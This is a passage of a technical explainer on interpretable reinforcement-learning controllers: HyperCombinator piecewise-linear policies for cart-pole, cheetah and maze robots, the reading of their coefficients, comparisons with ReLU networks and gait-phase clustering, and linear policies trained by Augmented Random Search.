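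The "Gumbel" part is random noise added to the scores, so that a lower-scoring sub-policy is sometimes chosen. Wabartha and Pineau used this noise only when updating the policy. Whenever the agent acted in the simulator, during training or afterwards, it used the sub-policy with the highest score. Wabartha and Pineau contrast their design with an earlier one by Akrour and colleagues (2018), which blends the sub-policies in proportion to their softmax shares. The blended coefficients in use at any moment need not match any row of the table.

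The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC). Besides the policy, or actor, SAC trains two critics, networks that estimate how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. SAC uses the lower of the two estimates and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It also rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly, which keeps the agent exploring.

During training, the action is drawn at random from a distribution. The coefficients set the centre of the distribution, and a separate neural network sets its width. At evaluation, Wabartha and Pineau dropped the random part, so the force is exactly 10·tanh(z). The final policy uses neither the critics nor the width network, so their opacity doesn't make it harder to read.

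Training can go wrong by collapsing. If the selector learns to give one sub-policy the highest score everywhere, the other seven go unused and the policy is an ordinary linear controller. To discourage this, Wabartha and Pineau reward the policy for spreading its choices. They take a batch of 1,024 recorded states, work out the share p_i of the batch assigned to each sub-policy, and compute the entropy

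H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

This entropy is zero if one sub-policy gets every state and reaches its maximum, about 2.08, if all eight get equal shares. Because it is computed after averaging over the batch, the selector can put all its probability on one sub-policy in each state and still get the full bonus.

The bonus has a weight of 0.001, so it adds at most 0.002 to an objective in which the critics' estimates can approach 100 for a policy that keeps the pole up. It is unlikely to make the agent use a sub-policy that does noticeably worse, but it can affect the choice between two that do equally well.

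### The published reading

Wabartha and Pineau interpret one trained agent with eight sub-policies in an appendix to their paper. They plot each sub-policy's coefficients and the order in which the agent used the sub-policies over an episode.

They state that some sub-policies swing the pole up and others stabilise it. In the appendix, they identify B0 as the sub-policy the agent mainly uses once the pole is up, but they don't name any sub-policy as responsible for the swing.

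B0 has a negative coefficient on the cart's velocity. According to the paper, a cart moving right causes the pole to tilt left, so the sub-policy pushes the cart left to balance it. The agent sometimes alternates between B0 and sub-policy 1, which both have a large positive coefficient on the feature the paper calls cos θ and describes as near zero when the pole is stable. The paper says that if the pole tilts right, this positive coefficient moves the cart right, under the pole.

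Two other sub-policies, B2 and B6, have almost the same coefficients. The agent used B6 only during a long stretch when it was otherwise using B2.

In the plot of choices over time, a switch from B2 to B6, which hardly changes the force, looks just like a switch from B0 to B2. Counting switches, or assuming that eight sub-policies mean eight behaviours, would therefore overestimate how much the agent varies its response. The entropy bonus may help explain the duplicates, because it depends only on how often each sub-policy is chosen, so two copies of one useful sub-policy raise it as much as two different ones. In Wabartha and Pineau's maze experiments, the pattern of choices became harder to follow as training went on, and they similarly suggested that strong regularisation might have forced the agents to use as many sub-policies as possible.

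One way to check whether B6 duplicates B2 is to use B2 wherever the selector chooses B6 and see whether the return drops. Comparing raw coefficients by eye is less reliable because the features have different ranges.

### Is "cos θ" really a cosine?

The description of the large coefficient does not fit a cosine of the angle from upright. That cosine is 1 when the pole is balanced and is the same whether the pole leans left or right. With a coefficient of 2, a lean of 0.1 radians in either direction would contribute 1.99. The term would push the cart to the right with almost constant force and would not correct the lean.

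The Control Suite measures the angle from upright. Its swing-up task starts the pole close to π, where it hangs down, and its balancing task starts it close to 0. mjlab and ManiSkill use the same convention in their versions. The Control Suite's code passes the features to the policy in a different order from the one in the appendix.

| Place in the list | Label in the appendix | Feature in the Control Suite | Value when balanced at the centre |
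|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | Cart position | 0 |
| 2 | sin θ | Cosine of the angle from upright | 1 |
| 3 | cos θ | Sine of the angle from upright | 0 |
| 4 | ẋ | Cart velocity | 0 |
| 5 | θ̇ | Angular velocity | 0 |

The third number is near zero when the pole is balanced and positive when it leans right, which is how Wabartha and Pineau describe their "cos θ". The simplest explanation is that they swapped the sine and cosine labels. They may instead have measured θ from the horizontal. The cosine would then be the pole's horizontal component and the labels would be correct, though the simulator uses a different convention. *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 workshop version, gives the same list and interpretation, so the order was not a last-minute mistake.

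Under either explanation, the large coefficient belongs to the sideways lean, and the authors describe its effect correctly. It also has the sign and size needed for balancing. Near upright, the force per radian of lean must exceed the combined weight of the cart and pole. The cart alone weighs about 9.8 newtons and a full action gives 10 newtons, so the coefficient must be at least about 1, even if the pole weighed nothing.

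The coefficient marked "sin θ" could also be misread as the response to lean, but it multiplies the pole's height. Near the top the height is almost constant, so its contribution is effectively part of the constant term.

### Can B0 balance the pole by itself?

Cart velocity is fourth in both lists, so the mix-up over sine and cosine does not affect its coefficient in B0. That coefficient is negative, but the sign condition for balancing requires it to be positive.

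The condition carries over to B0 with little change. The force must be zero when everything is at rest, so the sum before tanh is zero too. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, so B0's coefficients, times 10 newtons, replace the coefficients in the linear equations. The Control Suite's pole is a rod with its mass spread along it, which changes the numbers in the stability polynomial but not the required signs of the position and velocity coefficients. The rail's friction is negligible. B0 alone therefore cannot bring the cart and pole to rest and keep them there, whatever its other four coefficients are.

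Accelerating the cart to the right makes the pole tilt left. The paper's explanation wrongly attributes this tilt to the cart's moving right. At a steady speed, an upright pole behaves just as it would on a stationary cart. If the cart has just accelerated to the right, the pole may well be leaning left, and a push to the left is then correct. But the lean coefficient already provides that push, whether or not the cart is moving.

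Suppose the pole is upright and the cart is rolling steadily to the right. The negative velocity coefficient brakes the cart, which tips the pole to the right. The lean terms must then push the cart right to catch the pole, and the cart can end up going faster than before.

The worked cart gives an idea of how quickly this leads to trouble. Its controller was F = 0.1x + 0.4ẋ + 17.1θ + 4.4θ̇. Changing the velocity coefficient to −0.4 and keeping the others gives the polynomial

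s⁴ + 4.8s³ + 6s² − 4s + 1 = 0.

Two of its roots, 0.26 ± 0.21i, have a positive real part, so disturbances double about every 2.6 seconds. B0 has different coefficients and could fail faster or slower.

Growth at that rate would be easy to miss in this task. An episode lasts ten seconds, including the swing-up, and a disturbance that doubled every 2.6 seconds would grow only about fourteenfold in that time. A cart that started a few centimetres from its resting point could still be on the rail at the end. The reward would hardly reflect the drift either, because it doesn't depend on the cart's speed and being off centre can reduce it by no more than half.

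None of this means that the agent fails to balance the pole, because the agent is more than B0. Its selector can respond to the cart's velocity as well, by changing how often each sub-policy acts. Suppose that two sub-policies both have a velocity coefficient of −0.4 newtons per metre per second, but one of them pushes 2 newtons further to the right than the other. If the agent alternates quickly, the cart responds roughly to the average force. Let the share of time spent in the right-pushing sub-policy rise by 0.4 for each extra metre per second of cart speed. The average response to velocity is then

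−0.4 + 0.4 × 2 = +0.4 newtons per metre per second,

which is the value in the stable controller. Neither sub-policy has the right sign, but the pair does. Control theorists have long known that switching between unstable controllers can produce a stable system, and that switching between stable ones can produce an unstable one.

The agent's alternation between B0 and sub-policy 1 could produce an effect of this kind, but the appendix does not report how the switching depends on the cart's velocity, so we can't confirm it. The agent may also never settle, and keep the pole up while the cart drifts slowly back and forth.

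Training could also have produced the negative coefficient without much pressure in favour of it. In the states where B0 is active, the cart's velocity, the lean and the angular velocity probably rise and fall together. If so, the sign of any one coefficient means little, as with age and experience in the wage model. A negative sign is the right one while the pole hangs, which may or may not be relevant.

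To separate these possibilities, one could start the pole upright, lock the selector on B0, and watch the cart for about a minute. If the cart runs away with the selector locked but not with it free, switching between sub-policies helps balance the pole. For now, we can say that the agent mostly uses B0 while the pole is up, and that B0 responds to lean as balancing requires. Its velocity coefficient cannot be what makes the balance stable.

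### Six properties, two of them missing

Wabartha and Pineau do not present the coefficients as a full explanation. Before describing their design, they list six properties that an interpretable piecewise-linear policy should ideally have and say which ones the HyperCombinator lacks.

| Property | Requirement | HyperCombinator |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-policy transparency | A person can easily follow how the active sub-policy computes the action | Yes, it is a weighted sum |
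| Assignation transparency | A person can easily follow how the features determine which sub-policy is active | No, a neural network decides |
| Separation | Exactly one sub-policy acts at each step, in training and in evaluation | Yes, there is no blending |
| Counterfactual reasoning | A person can compare the active sub-policy with the other possible ones | Yes, there are at most eight |
| Generalisation | Each sub-policy applies to similar inputs | In practice, because a few sub-policies must cover all states |
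| Causality | The explanation justifies each feature's causal influence on success at the task | No |

The counterfactual property covers only the sub-policies' actions, not the selector's choice between them. For any state, a person can compute all eight sums and see what each sub-policy would have done. They would have to probe the network's 2.1 million weights by trial and error to find out how the state would have had to differ for the selector to choose another sub-policy.

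The authors conclude that their policy is interpretable given the choice of sub-policy. They attribute the lack of causal explanations to the opaque selector, but a readable selector would provide only part of the explanation, because a feature's effect on success also depends on the body, as it did with the balancing controller.

### A feature with a coefficient of zero everywhere

Wabartha and Pineau point out that a feature can help to determine which coefficients apply while its own coefficient is zero. Take a policy with two features, x₁ and x₂:

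a = x₁ if x₂ is positive, and a = −x₁ otherwise.

It has two sub-policies, and this is the whole table.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-policy 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-policy 2 | −1 | 0 |

The column for x₂ contains only zeros, yet x₂ sets the direction of every action. If x₁ is 0.5, moving x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the action from 0.5 to −0.5, but moving it from 0.1 to 100 leaves the action at 0.5.

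The usual measures all miss this. The sensitivity of the action to x₂ is zero except at the border, where it is undefined, and the contribution and standardised coefficient of x₂ are also zero. If the agent uses each sub-policy half the time, averaging over them makes the coefficient on x₁ zero as well, so neither feature appears to have any effect.

In the swing-up, the pole's height could easily play the role of x₂. Whether the cart should be pumping or catching depends heavily on the pole's height, so a good selector would probably use it. But a height coefficient would do little in a sub-policy for catching, because the height barely changes near the top. Someone who looked only at the coefficients might conclude that height doesn't matter. A policy trained without it could not distinguish an upright pole from a hanging one, because the sine of the pole's angle is zero in both positions.

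Every feature enters the HyperCombinator twice, once through the selector and once through the weighted sum, so an experimenter can measure the missing influence by changing only the selector's copy. In the two-feature example, flipping the sign of x₂ in the selector's copy reverses the action, while flipping it in the sum's copy has no effect. For the cart and pole, the same procedure with the cart's velocity would show whether the selector makes up for B0's negative coefficient.

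Such a test covers only the states the experimenter tries, and it measures the effect on the next force, not on whether the pole stays up. With a selector simple enough to read, such as a linear one, the experimenter could see how each feature affects the choice without testing state by state.

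## A simulated cheetah that runs by cycling through sub-policies

Unlike the cart, which had one motor and had to swing its pole up only once, a running body has several motors and repeats the same movements with every stride. If its policy is piecewise linear, the same few sub-policies should recur in each stride, and a reader can follow their order even though a neural network selects them. Wabartha and Pineau tested this on a simulated cheetah.

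### Seventeen features and six motors

Cheetah run is another task from the DeepMind Control Suite. The cheetah is a flat figure that can tip and can move forwards, backwards, up or down, but not sideways. MotrixLab's *Half-Cheetah Robot* describes a torso with one back leg and one front leg, each with a thigh, a shin and a foot. Each of the six leg joints has a motor, so the policy has six actions.

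According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the reward is proportional to forward speed up to 10 metres per second. The cheetah earns at most 1 point per step, and an episode has 1,000 steps of 0.01 seconds each, so a return of 800 means an average speed of about 8 metres per second.

The policy receives 17 features. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) lists them by index for HalfCheetah, a similar task in Gymnasium. The Control Suite uses the same order.

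| Index | Feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | Height of the torso |
| 1 | Pitch of the torso (how far it tips forwards or back) |
| 2, 3, 4 | Angles of the back thigh, shin and foot |
| 5, 6, 7 | Angles of the front thigh, shin and foot |
| 8, 9, 10 | Forward speed, vertical speed, rate of pitch |
| 11 to 16 | Angular speeds of the six joints, in the same order |

The inputs leave out the cheetah's horizontal position, so the policy cannot depend on how far the cheetah has run. Each sub-policy has 17 coefficients for each of six motors, or 102 in all. A HyperCombinator with eight sub-policies has 816 coefficients, plus six constants that all the sub-policies share.

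### Reading the sequence and the table together

Wabartha and Pineau show one trained agent in two displays. The first plots which of its eight sub-policies the agent used at each of the first 200 steps, or two seconds of running. The agent cycles through the sub-policies, using each for several steps, and each cycle looks like a diagonal on the plot.

The second display is a table of coefficients for one of the six motors, with the sub-policies numbered from 0. To use both displays, a reader picks a moment in the stride, notes which sub-policy was active, and looks up its coefficients in the table. These give the exact formula for that motor's command at that moment, before tanh squashes it.

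The paper compares sub-policies 2 and 3, whose coefficients have the same signs on features 1 to 5 and opposite signs on feature 0. In the Control Suite's order, feature 0 is the torso's height, and features 1 to 5 are the torso's pitch, the three angles of the back leg and the angle of the front thigh. With this order, an increase in any of features 1 to 5 would change the motor's command in the same direction under both sub-policies, while a higher torso would increase the command under one and decrease it under the other.

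This translation is probably correct, but Wabartha and Pineau refer to the features only by number, and their labels for the cart and pole did not match the Control Suite's order.

The paper also does not say which motor the table describes. The table contains 136 of the agent's 816 coefficients, and the rest belong to the other five motors. The selector changes the formulas for all six motors at once, so sub-policies 2 and 3 could be similar for this motor and very different for the others. It is unclear what the cheetah is doing when each sub-policy is active. A change in the response to height would make sense if one sub-policy worked in the air and the other on the ground, but checking this would require pictures of the cheetah while each is active.

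The cycle shows that eight linear rules are enough for a fast gait, and that one rule can serve for several steps in a row. The selector uses only the current features, so if the gait repeats, its choices have to repeat too. The repetition therefore does not show that the agent has an internal clock or a plan for the stride.

### Coefficients that look like reactions

Some of the cheetah's coefficients would be easy to misread even in a complete table. At a full run, forward speed stays near 8 metres per second, so a coefficient of 0.1 on speed adds an almost steady 0.8 to the sum. That term works mostly as a constant, like the cosine term in the cart-pole task, though it may look like a reaction to speed.

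The legs also have springs. The spring in the front shin's joint resists with 120 newton metres per radian, while the motor there can supply at most 60 newton metres. In units of the motor's full torque, the spring therefore acts like a coefficient of −2 on the joint's angle. If the table for this motor had a coefficient of +1 on the same angle, the motor would halve the joint's effective stiffness for small commands, although the coefficient alone would suggest that the motor was driving the joint away from its resting position.

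Coefficients for different motors also need to be compared with care, because a full command produces 120 newton metres at the back thigh but only 30 at the front foot. Equal coefficients can therefore represent torques that differ by a factor of four. The motors may also be saturated for much of the stride, because this cheetah's reward does not penalise effort. HalfCheetah's reward does, by subtracting a tenth of the sum of the squared actions, according to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*.

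### Why an ordinary network cannot be read this way

A network of rectified linear units is also piecewise linear, so in principle it has a sequence and a table too. A very small network shows where its linear formulas come from. Let it have two features and two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and let the action be a = h₁ − h₂. Which formula applies depends on which units are on, meaning above zero.

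| Units that are on | Action |
|---|---|
| Both | 2x₂ |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ |
| Second only | −x₁ + x₂ |
| Neither | 0 |

Even two units, each either on or off, produce four formulas, and none of them is stored directly in the network's weights. The standard SAC policy that Wabartha and Pineau used for comparison has 2,048 units in two hidden layers of 1,024, and switching any one of them on or off can change the coefficients.

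On Cheetah run, this policy used about 950 linear functions in 1,000 steps, so it returned to an earlier one only about 50 times. A table of all the coefficients used in those ten seconds of running would have about 97,000 entries. The cheetah's strides are similar but never identical, and a tiny difference is enough to switch a unit on or off, which changes the linear function. The HyperCombinator changes functions only when the state crosses a border between sub-policies.

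The network may behave in fewer than 950 distinct ways, because switching one unit among 2,048 may barely change the coefficients. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that the functions share many parameters. A reader would have to find out which functions are nearly the same before a table of this size could be useful.

Most of this fragmentation is present before the policy learns to run. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 32 to 192 hidden units on four simulated bodies, including HalfCheetah. They recorded which units were on and counted how often the pattern changed along a run. Along the path of a fully trained HalfCheetah policy, the number of changes rose by only about 50% over training. They had expected training to create many small regions where the policy spends its time, because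 small regions allow finer control.

The number of regions depended mainly on the number of units, and random actions produced paths that crossed the regions about as densely as the trained policy's paths did. A count of linear functions therefore largely measures the network's size. Cohan and colleagues also found that their HalfCheetah policies returned to earlier regions, which they attributed to the cyclic gait. Their networks were less than a tenth the size of the one that used 950 functions, which suggests that a smaller network might be readable.

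### Shrinking the network instead

Wabartha and Pineau tested this idea by training 24 SAC policy designs ten times each on Cheetah run. The designs had one to three hidden layers, with 2 to 256 units per layer. The larger networks reached a return of about 800, but no design reached 700 with fewer than about 200 linear functions per run. With 100 functions or fewer, the return was barely above 600. The HyperCombinator with eight sub-policies reached a higher return than the largest of these networks.

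They also tried an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute values of a network's weights, which drives many of the weights towards zero. The table gives some of the results.

| Hidden units | Penalty | Return | Linear functions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 1,024 | 0.0000001 | 823 | 962 |
| Two layers of 1,024 | 0.00001 | 815 | 917 |
| Two layers of 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 1 |
| One layer of 4 | 0.00001 | 429 | 10 |

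The large network ran well with over 900 functions, or used a single one and hardly moved. The change happened somewhere between penalties of 0.00001 and 0.0001, and they tested nothing in between. A network with one layer of 32 units also stopped moving, but they gave it only penalties of 0.1 or more. The results rule out the combinations they tried, though a penalty in the gap might do better. (Training a small network to imitate a large one failed as well.)

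The HyperCombinator avoids this trade-off by using a large network to select among eight simple formulas. The borders between the regions where each formula applies can be very intricate, while a small network has both few formulas and simple borders. Some of the HyperCombinator's advantage therefore comes from its selector, which nobody can read.

A decision tree with a linear controller at each leaf would make the selector readable too. Wabartha and Pineau tried one such method, by Qiu and Zhu (2021), on Cheetah run. The tree shrank to a single linear controller, and its return stayed below 400. An ordinary neural network trained with the same learning algorithm also levelled off just below 400, so the algorithm may have limited the return. Wabartha and Pineau got better results when they trained the trees with SAC, but these were still mostly below the HyperCombinator's. The SAC version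 also blended the actions of all the leaves, which made it harder to read.

### The price of eight sub-policies

Wabartha and Pineau compared HyperCombinators with the standard SAC network on 23 Control Suite tasks, using ten training runs per task and comparing scores after about a million steps. Their main measure is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which has a maximum of 1.

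| Policy | Interquartile mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 sub-policies | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| 64 sub-policies | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| SAC network | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.88 |

The loss is small but clear with eight sub-policies, while the interval with 64 overlaps SAC's. The eight-sub-policy version was at most 3% worse than SAC on 57% of the tasks, and the 64-sub-policy version on 78%. Because the interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of the scores, it could hide a few tasks on which a HyperCombinator fails badly. The HyperCombinators' results also varied more between training runs.

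The method works best on cheetah run, the task used to choose the selector's size and the strength of the entropy bonus. All the other tasks used the same settings.

How much performance is lost by using a readable controller also depends on how long training lasts. In runs of 5 million steps on Cheetah run, both HyperCombinators were ahead of SAC for roughly the first million steps and behind it afterwards, so the benchmark stopped at about the most favourable point for them. A similar pattern appeared later in training for a simulated humanoid. Both versions led between about 1 and 3 million steps on standing and running, but only the version with 64 sub-policies did on walking. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that reusing a few sub-policies speeds up early learning because an improvement in one state carries over to many others. Given enough training, SAC's more flexible network catches up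 with the HyperCombinators or overtakes them.

Walker walk, in which a two-legged body has to walk, needs very few sub-policies. With only four, the average return was above 900 after 2.5 million steps. It rose as the number doubled up to 128, where it came close to SAC's, then fell at 256. The authors suspect that learning to choose among so many is difficult. Since Walker has 24 features and six motors, four sub-policies give nearly all of the performance with 576 coefficients, which a patient person could still read, while 128 have over 18,000.

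A HyperCombinator's action can jump when the selector switches sub-policies, which might make the policy fragile. To test this, Wabartha and Pineau let trained cheetahs run for 100 steps, replaced their actions with random ones for the next 100, and then gave control back to the policy. They repeated this 100 times for each type of policy. HyperCombinators lost no more return than SAC overall, and in the example shown, the agent went back to its usual cycle of sub-policies. The policy has no memory, so it must have resumed the cycle using only the current features. The test covered only one second of random torques, and a steady push or a slope could have a different effect.

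### A maze where the pattern can fade

Wabartha and Pineau also used HyperCombinators to steer a four-legged robot through mazes. The robot received a reward only for reaching its goal, so they combined the HyperCombinator with RIS, an existing algorithm that trains a policy using imagined halfway points. The version with 64 sub-policies did well in all four mazes, and the version with eight solved the simplest, a U-shaped corridor, most of the time. All versions needed more training than the ordinary network and failed more often.

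In one successful run, the agent alternated between sub-policies 0 and 1 to walk straight and between 2 and 3 to turn. It also used 2 and 3 at the very start, before reaching any corner, because, as a video showed, the robot had started out facing the wrong way. This interpretation has stronger support than any based on the cheetah displays, because the video separately records what the body was doing.

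The pattern does not always last. The table shows how many steps two agents needed to reach the goal in the U-shaped maze at four points in training.

| Training steps | 8 sub-policies | 64 sub-policies |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Not reached in 600 | 410 |
| 1,000,000 | 408 | 327 |
| 1,500,000 | 314 | 295 |
| 2,000,000 | 255 | 252 |

By the end, the agent with eight sub-policies had three clear phases, one for each corridor. The agent with 64 began with a clear repeating pattern but gradually lost it. Besides the possible effect of regularisation, Wabartha and Pineau suggest that this agent may have overfitted the maze, gaining speed by reusing its sub-policies less. But the two agents finished almost equally fast, so in this pair losing the pattern did not bring any extra speed. The entropy bonus may have mattered more with 64 sub-policies, because using them all equally often means dividing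 the route into many more kinds of segment.

In a Π-shaped maze, an agent with 16 sub-policies reached the goal after 1.5 million training steps but used its sub-policies in no obvious pattern. After 2 million steps, it failed again. Its coefficients could still be inspected, but the order in which it used the sub-policies no longer helped to interpret them.

### Phases in an ordinary network's gait

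Researchers can also look for the parts of a stride without changing the network. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes layer-wise relevance propagation, a common tool for explaining a network's decisions, which passes the network's output back layer by layer until each input has a share. For a network of rectified linear units, Ancona and colleagues showed that a basic version gives the same result as multiplying each input by the output's current sensitivity to it. Each input's share is then its contribution under whichever linear function is active.

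For the cheetah, this would produce 17 contributions per motor at every step, with nothing to group the steps into a stride. Yasui and colleagues criticize relevance propagation and similar methods for this. They instead divide the gait into phases and study which features matter in each one.

They recorded 5,000 steps of a HalfCheetah policy, a network with two layers of 256 units, and compressed the 17 features into two numbers that kept similar states close together. They then grouped the states into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one. This gave ten phases. The cheetah flies with its legs extended, lands on the front leg, pulls the back leg in, leans back and takes off again. It then either begins a new stride or goes through four more phases that include another landing. Of 546 visits to the take-off phase, 276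 led directly to a new stride and 244 to the longer route.

For each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted a surrogate that gives every feature its own curve and adds the curves together:

a = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₇(x₁₇) + b.

A linear controller is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the air, the torso's height, its vertical speed and the thigh angles strongly influenced the joints. During take-off, the pitch rate influenced the torques more when the longer route followed. Take-off accounts for only 11% of the steps, so a feature that mattered only there would look unimportant in an average over the whole run.

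From this, they conclude that the body's rate of pitch determines which route the policy takes. But the surrogates predict torques, not routes. The rate of pitch could affect the torques more before the longer route without being the reason the policy takes that route. A direct test would be to change only the rate of pitch during take-off and see which route follows.

The surrogates explained between 61% and 90% of the variation in the torques, and the least for the front leg's landing. The published comparisons also use the absolute size of each contribution, so they do not show whether a feature increased or decreased a torque. The HyperCombinator's coefficients give both the sign and the exact formula. But Yasui and colleagues matched their phases to pictures of the cheetah, and doing the same for the HyperCombinator's sub-policies would make them much easier to interpret.

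They also describe the phases as something the policy has acquired internally. But their clusters come from the recorded states of the body, which would repeat in any steady runner. The HyperCombinator's switches, by contrast, mark where the program changes its formula.

Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) reported in a follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, that the method did not find consistent phases for two other bodies, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. One problem was that the method tended to merge separate phases, because the next cluster is easy to predict if the body usually stays in the same one. They added the action, the next state and the next action to the data, and chose the number of clusters with a new score that is higher when the body leaves a phase for a predictable next one. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah,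 from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant, and from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D.

Walker2D could have a regular gait despite its low score. If every phase lasts n time steps and always leads to the same next phase, the score is 1/n², so a perfect cycle of seven-step phases scores only 0.02. HalfCheetah's phases last about one step each, partly because its time steps are 0.05 seconds long, compared with 0.008 for Walker2D. The score would also be misleadingly low for the HyperCombinator's cheetah, since an agent that kept each sub-policy for five steps in a perfectly regular cycle would get 0.04.

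## Walking and running with a single matrix

The cheetah that cycled through eight sub-policies used a neural network to choose among them. Several years earlier, researchers had found that simulated bodies could run, hop and walk with a linear controller that applied the same matrix W at every step. The coefficients of W therefore describe the controller completely, but they are still hard to interpret because very different matrices can produce the same gait.

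### Linear policies on the standard benchmarks

In 2017, nearly all the leading results on simulated walking came from multilayer neural networks. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) tested whether these networks were necessary by training linear policies on six bodies from OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, HalfCheetah, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid.

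Their policies computed each action as Wx + b and added random noise to it during training. The learning algorithm, natural policy gradient, raised the probability of actions that had earned more reward than expected, while limiting how far the policy's behaviour could change in one update. The linear policies reached a return of 6,440 on the humanoid, compared with 6,482 for a published neural network, and 4,149 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,800.

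They also tried replacing the measured features with sines of random mixtures of those features. This raised HalfCheetah's return to 6,620, but each coefficient then multiplied the sine of a random mixture of joint angles and speeds, so a reader could not interpret it.

The gaits were fragile. The walker walked well when it started upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't correct its heading after something changed it. Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the training, in which every episode started from nearly the same state, so the policies worked only in the narrow range of states they usually visited. When some episodes started with the walker lying on the ground, a linear policy learned both to get up and to move forward, though its gait was less efficient than that of a policy with 500 sine-wave features.

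### Augmented Random Search

A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found good linear policies with an even simpler algorithm, Augmented Random Search (ARS). ARS changes the matrix at random and keeps more of the changes that help, without adding noise to the actions or calculating gradients.

The search starts with a matrix M of zeros. The algorithm draws a table δ of random numbers, the same size as M, and runs one episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. It does this for several random tables and then updates the matrix:

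M ← M + (α / bσ_R) · Σ (r₊ − r₋)δ.

Here r₊ and r₋ are the two returns for each δ, α sets the size of the step, b is the number of random tables used in the update, and σ_R is the standard deviation of their returns.

If a controller has only two coefficients, 2.0 and 0.5, and ν is 0.1 and δ is (1, −2), the algorithm tries (2.1, 0.3) and (1.9, 0.7). If the returns are 120 and 100, their difference is 20 and their standard deviation is 10. With α = 0.02 and a single random table, the update adds 0.04δ to the coefficients, which become 2.04 and 0.42.

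This basic form of random search is at least 50 years old. Mania and colleagues made three additions. The first is to divide by σ_R, which keeps the update steps from growing during training. This matters for the humanoid because a small change to a good matrix can make it fall, so the returns vary widely. Without the division, the update steps after 300 updates would have been about a thousand times larger than at the start. The second addition is to discard the random tables for which both returns were poor. The third is to normalise the features, without which the algorithm could not train the humanoid.

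### Converting the matrix to physical units

Normalising means subtracting each feature's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The policy then computes

a = M · (x − μ)/σ,

so the entries of M multiply normalised features, not angles and speeds. To get coefficients in physical units, divide each column of M by that feature's standard deviation:

W = M/σ, b = −Wμ.

Suppose torso height has a mean of 1.2 metres, a standard deviation of 0.05 metres and an entry of 0.3 in M. Its coefficient in W is then 0.3/0.05 = 6 per metre, and it adds −7.2 to the constant. A joint speed with the same entry in M but a standard deviation of 4 radians per second has a coefficient of only 0.075 in W.

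The entries of M are standardised coefficients, but they still need conversion because ARS computes μ and σ from every state since the start of training, including the early falls. A humanoid that has learned to walk might vary its torso height by only 0.01 metres. The standardised coefficient for torso height during walking would then be 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, a fifth of the entry in M.

Converting M to W also removes entries that have no effect. The humanoid in this benchmark has 376 features, 28 of which are always zero because they describe the fixed ground or motors that the body does not have. Their entries in M start at zero, but each update adds a multiple of the whole table δ, so they change along with the others. Someone who read M directly could mistake these random numbers for something the policy had learned. In W, these coefficients are exactly zero because ARS treats the standard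 deviation of a constant feature as infinite.

### Matrix sizes and returns

The table compares the linear policies with a neural network trained by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a common algorithm at the time.

| Body | Matrix (motors × features) | Coefficients | Linear, natural gradient | Linear, best from ARS | Network, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 × 8 | 16 | 366 | 365 | 131 |
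| Hopper | 3 × 11 | 33 | 3,651 | 3,909 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 × 17 | 102 | 4,149 | 6,722 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 6 × 17 | 102 | 5,234 | 11,389 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 8 × 111 | 888 | 4,607 | 5,146 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 17 × 376 | 6,392 | 6,440 | 11,600 | 6,482 |

The ARS column makes the method look better than it is, because it gives the best result over all the settings Mania and colleagues tried. A person could read the hopper's 33 coefficients in a few minutes, but the humanoid's 6,392 are too many to take in, even though both policies are linear.

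The humanoid's returns also differ more than they appear to, because it gets 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen. It can earn nearly 5,000 points in a 1,000-step episode by standing still. If both linear humanoids stayed up throughout, the one trained by natural gradient earned about 1,400 points for moving and the one trained by ARS about 6,600. At first, ARS often found policies that stood still, so Mania and colleagues removed the 5-point bonus during training and restored it for the final scores.

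Linear policies lagged behind the better networks on HalfCheetah. After 10 million steps of simulation, ARS averaged 5,024, while soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Wabartha and Pineau later used, reached about 11,500 with a neural network. Part of the gap came from the search rather than from linearity, since the best linear policy scored 6,722. That was still far below the network's return, so a single matrix may be too rigid for the fastest gaits. Policies with several linear pieces are one way to narrow this gap.

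### A hundred training runs

Each ARS run took little computation. Half of the humanoid runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes on one machine with 48 processors. Mania and colleagues could therefore use 100 runs per task, while most studies at the time judged an algorithm on fewer than ten. The 100 runs differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine all the random choices in a run.

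ARS succeeded in about 70% of runs on every body except Walker2d, where it succeeded in only 20%. Some failed runs would have succeeded with more training. Others had settled into a poor way of moving that small changes to the matrix could not improve.

The humanoids found many gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards, and moving in a swirling motion. These unusual gaits appeared in the runs that learned more slowly. The reward counts movement along one axis of the simulated world and does not require the humanoid to face the direction it moves.

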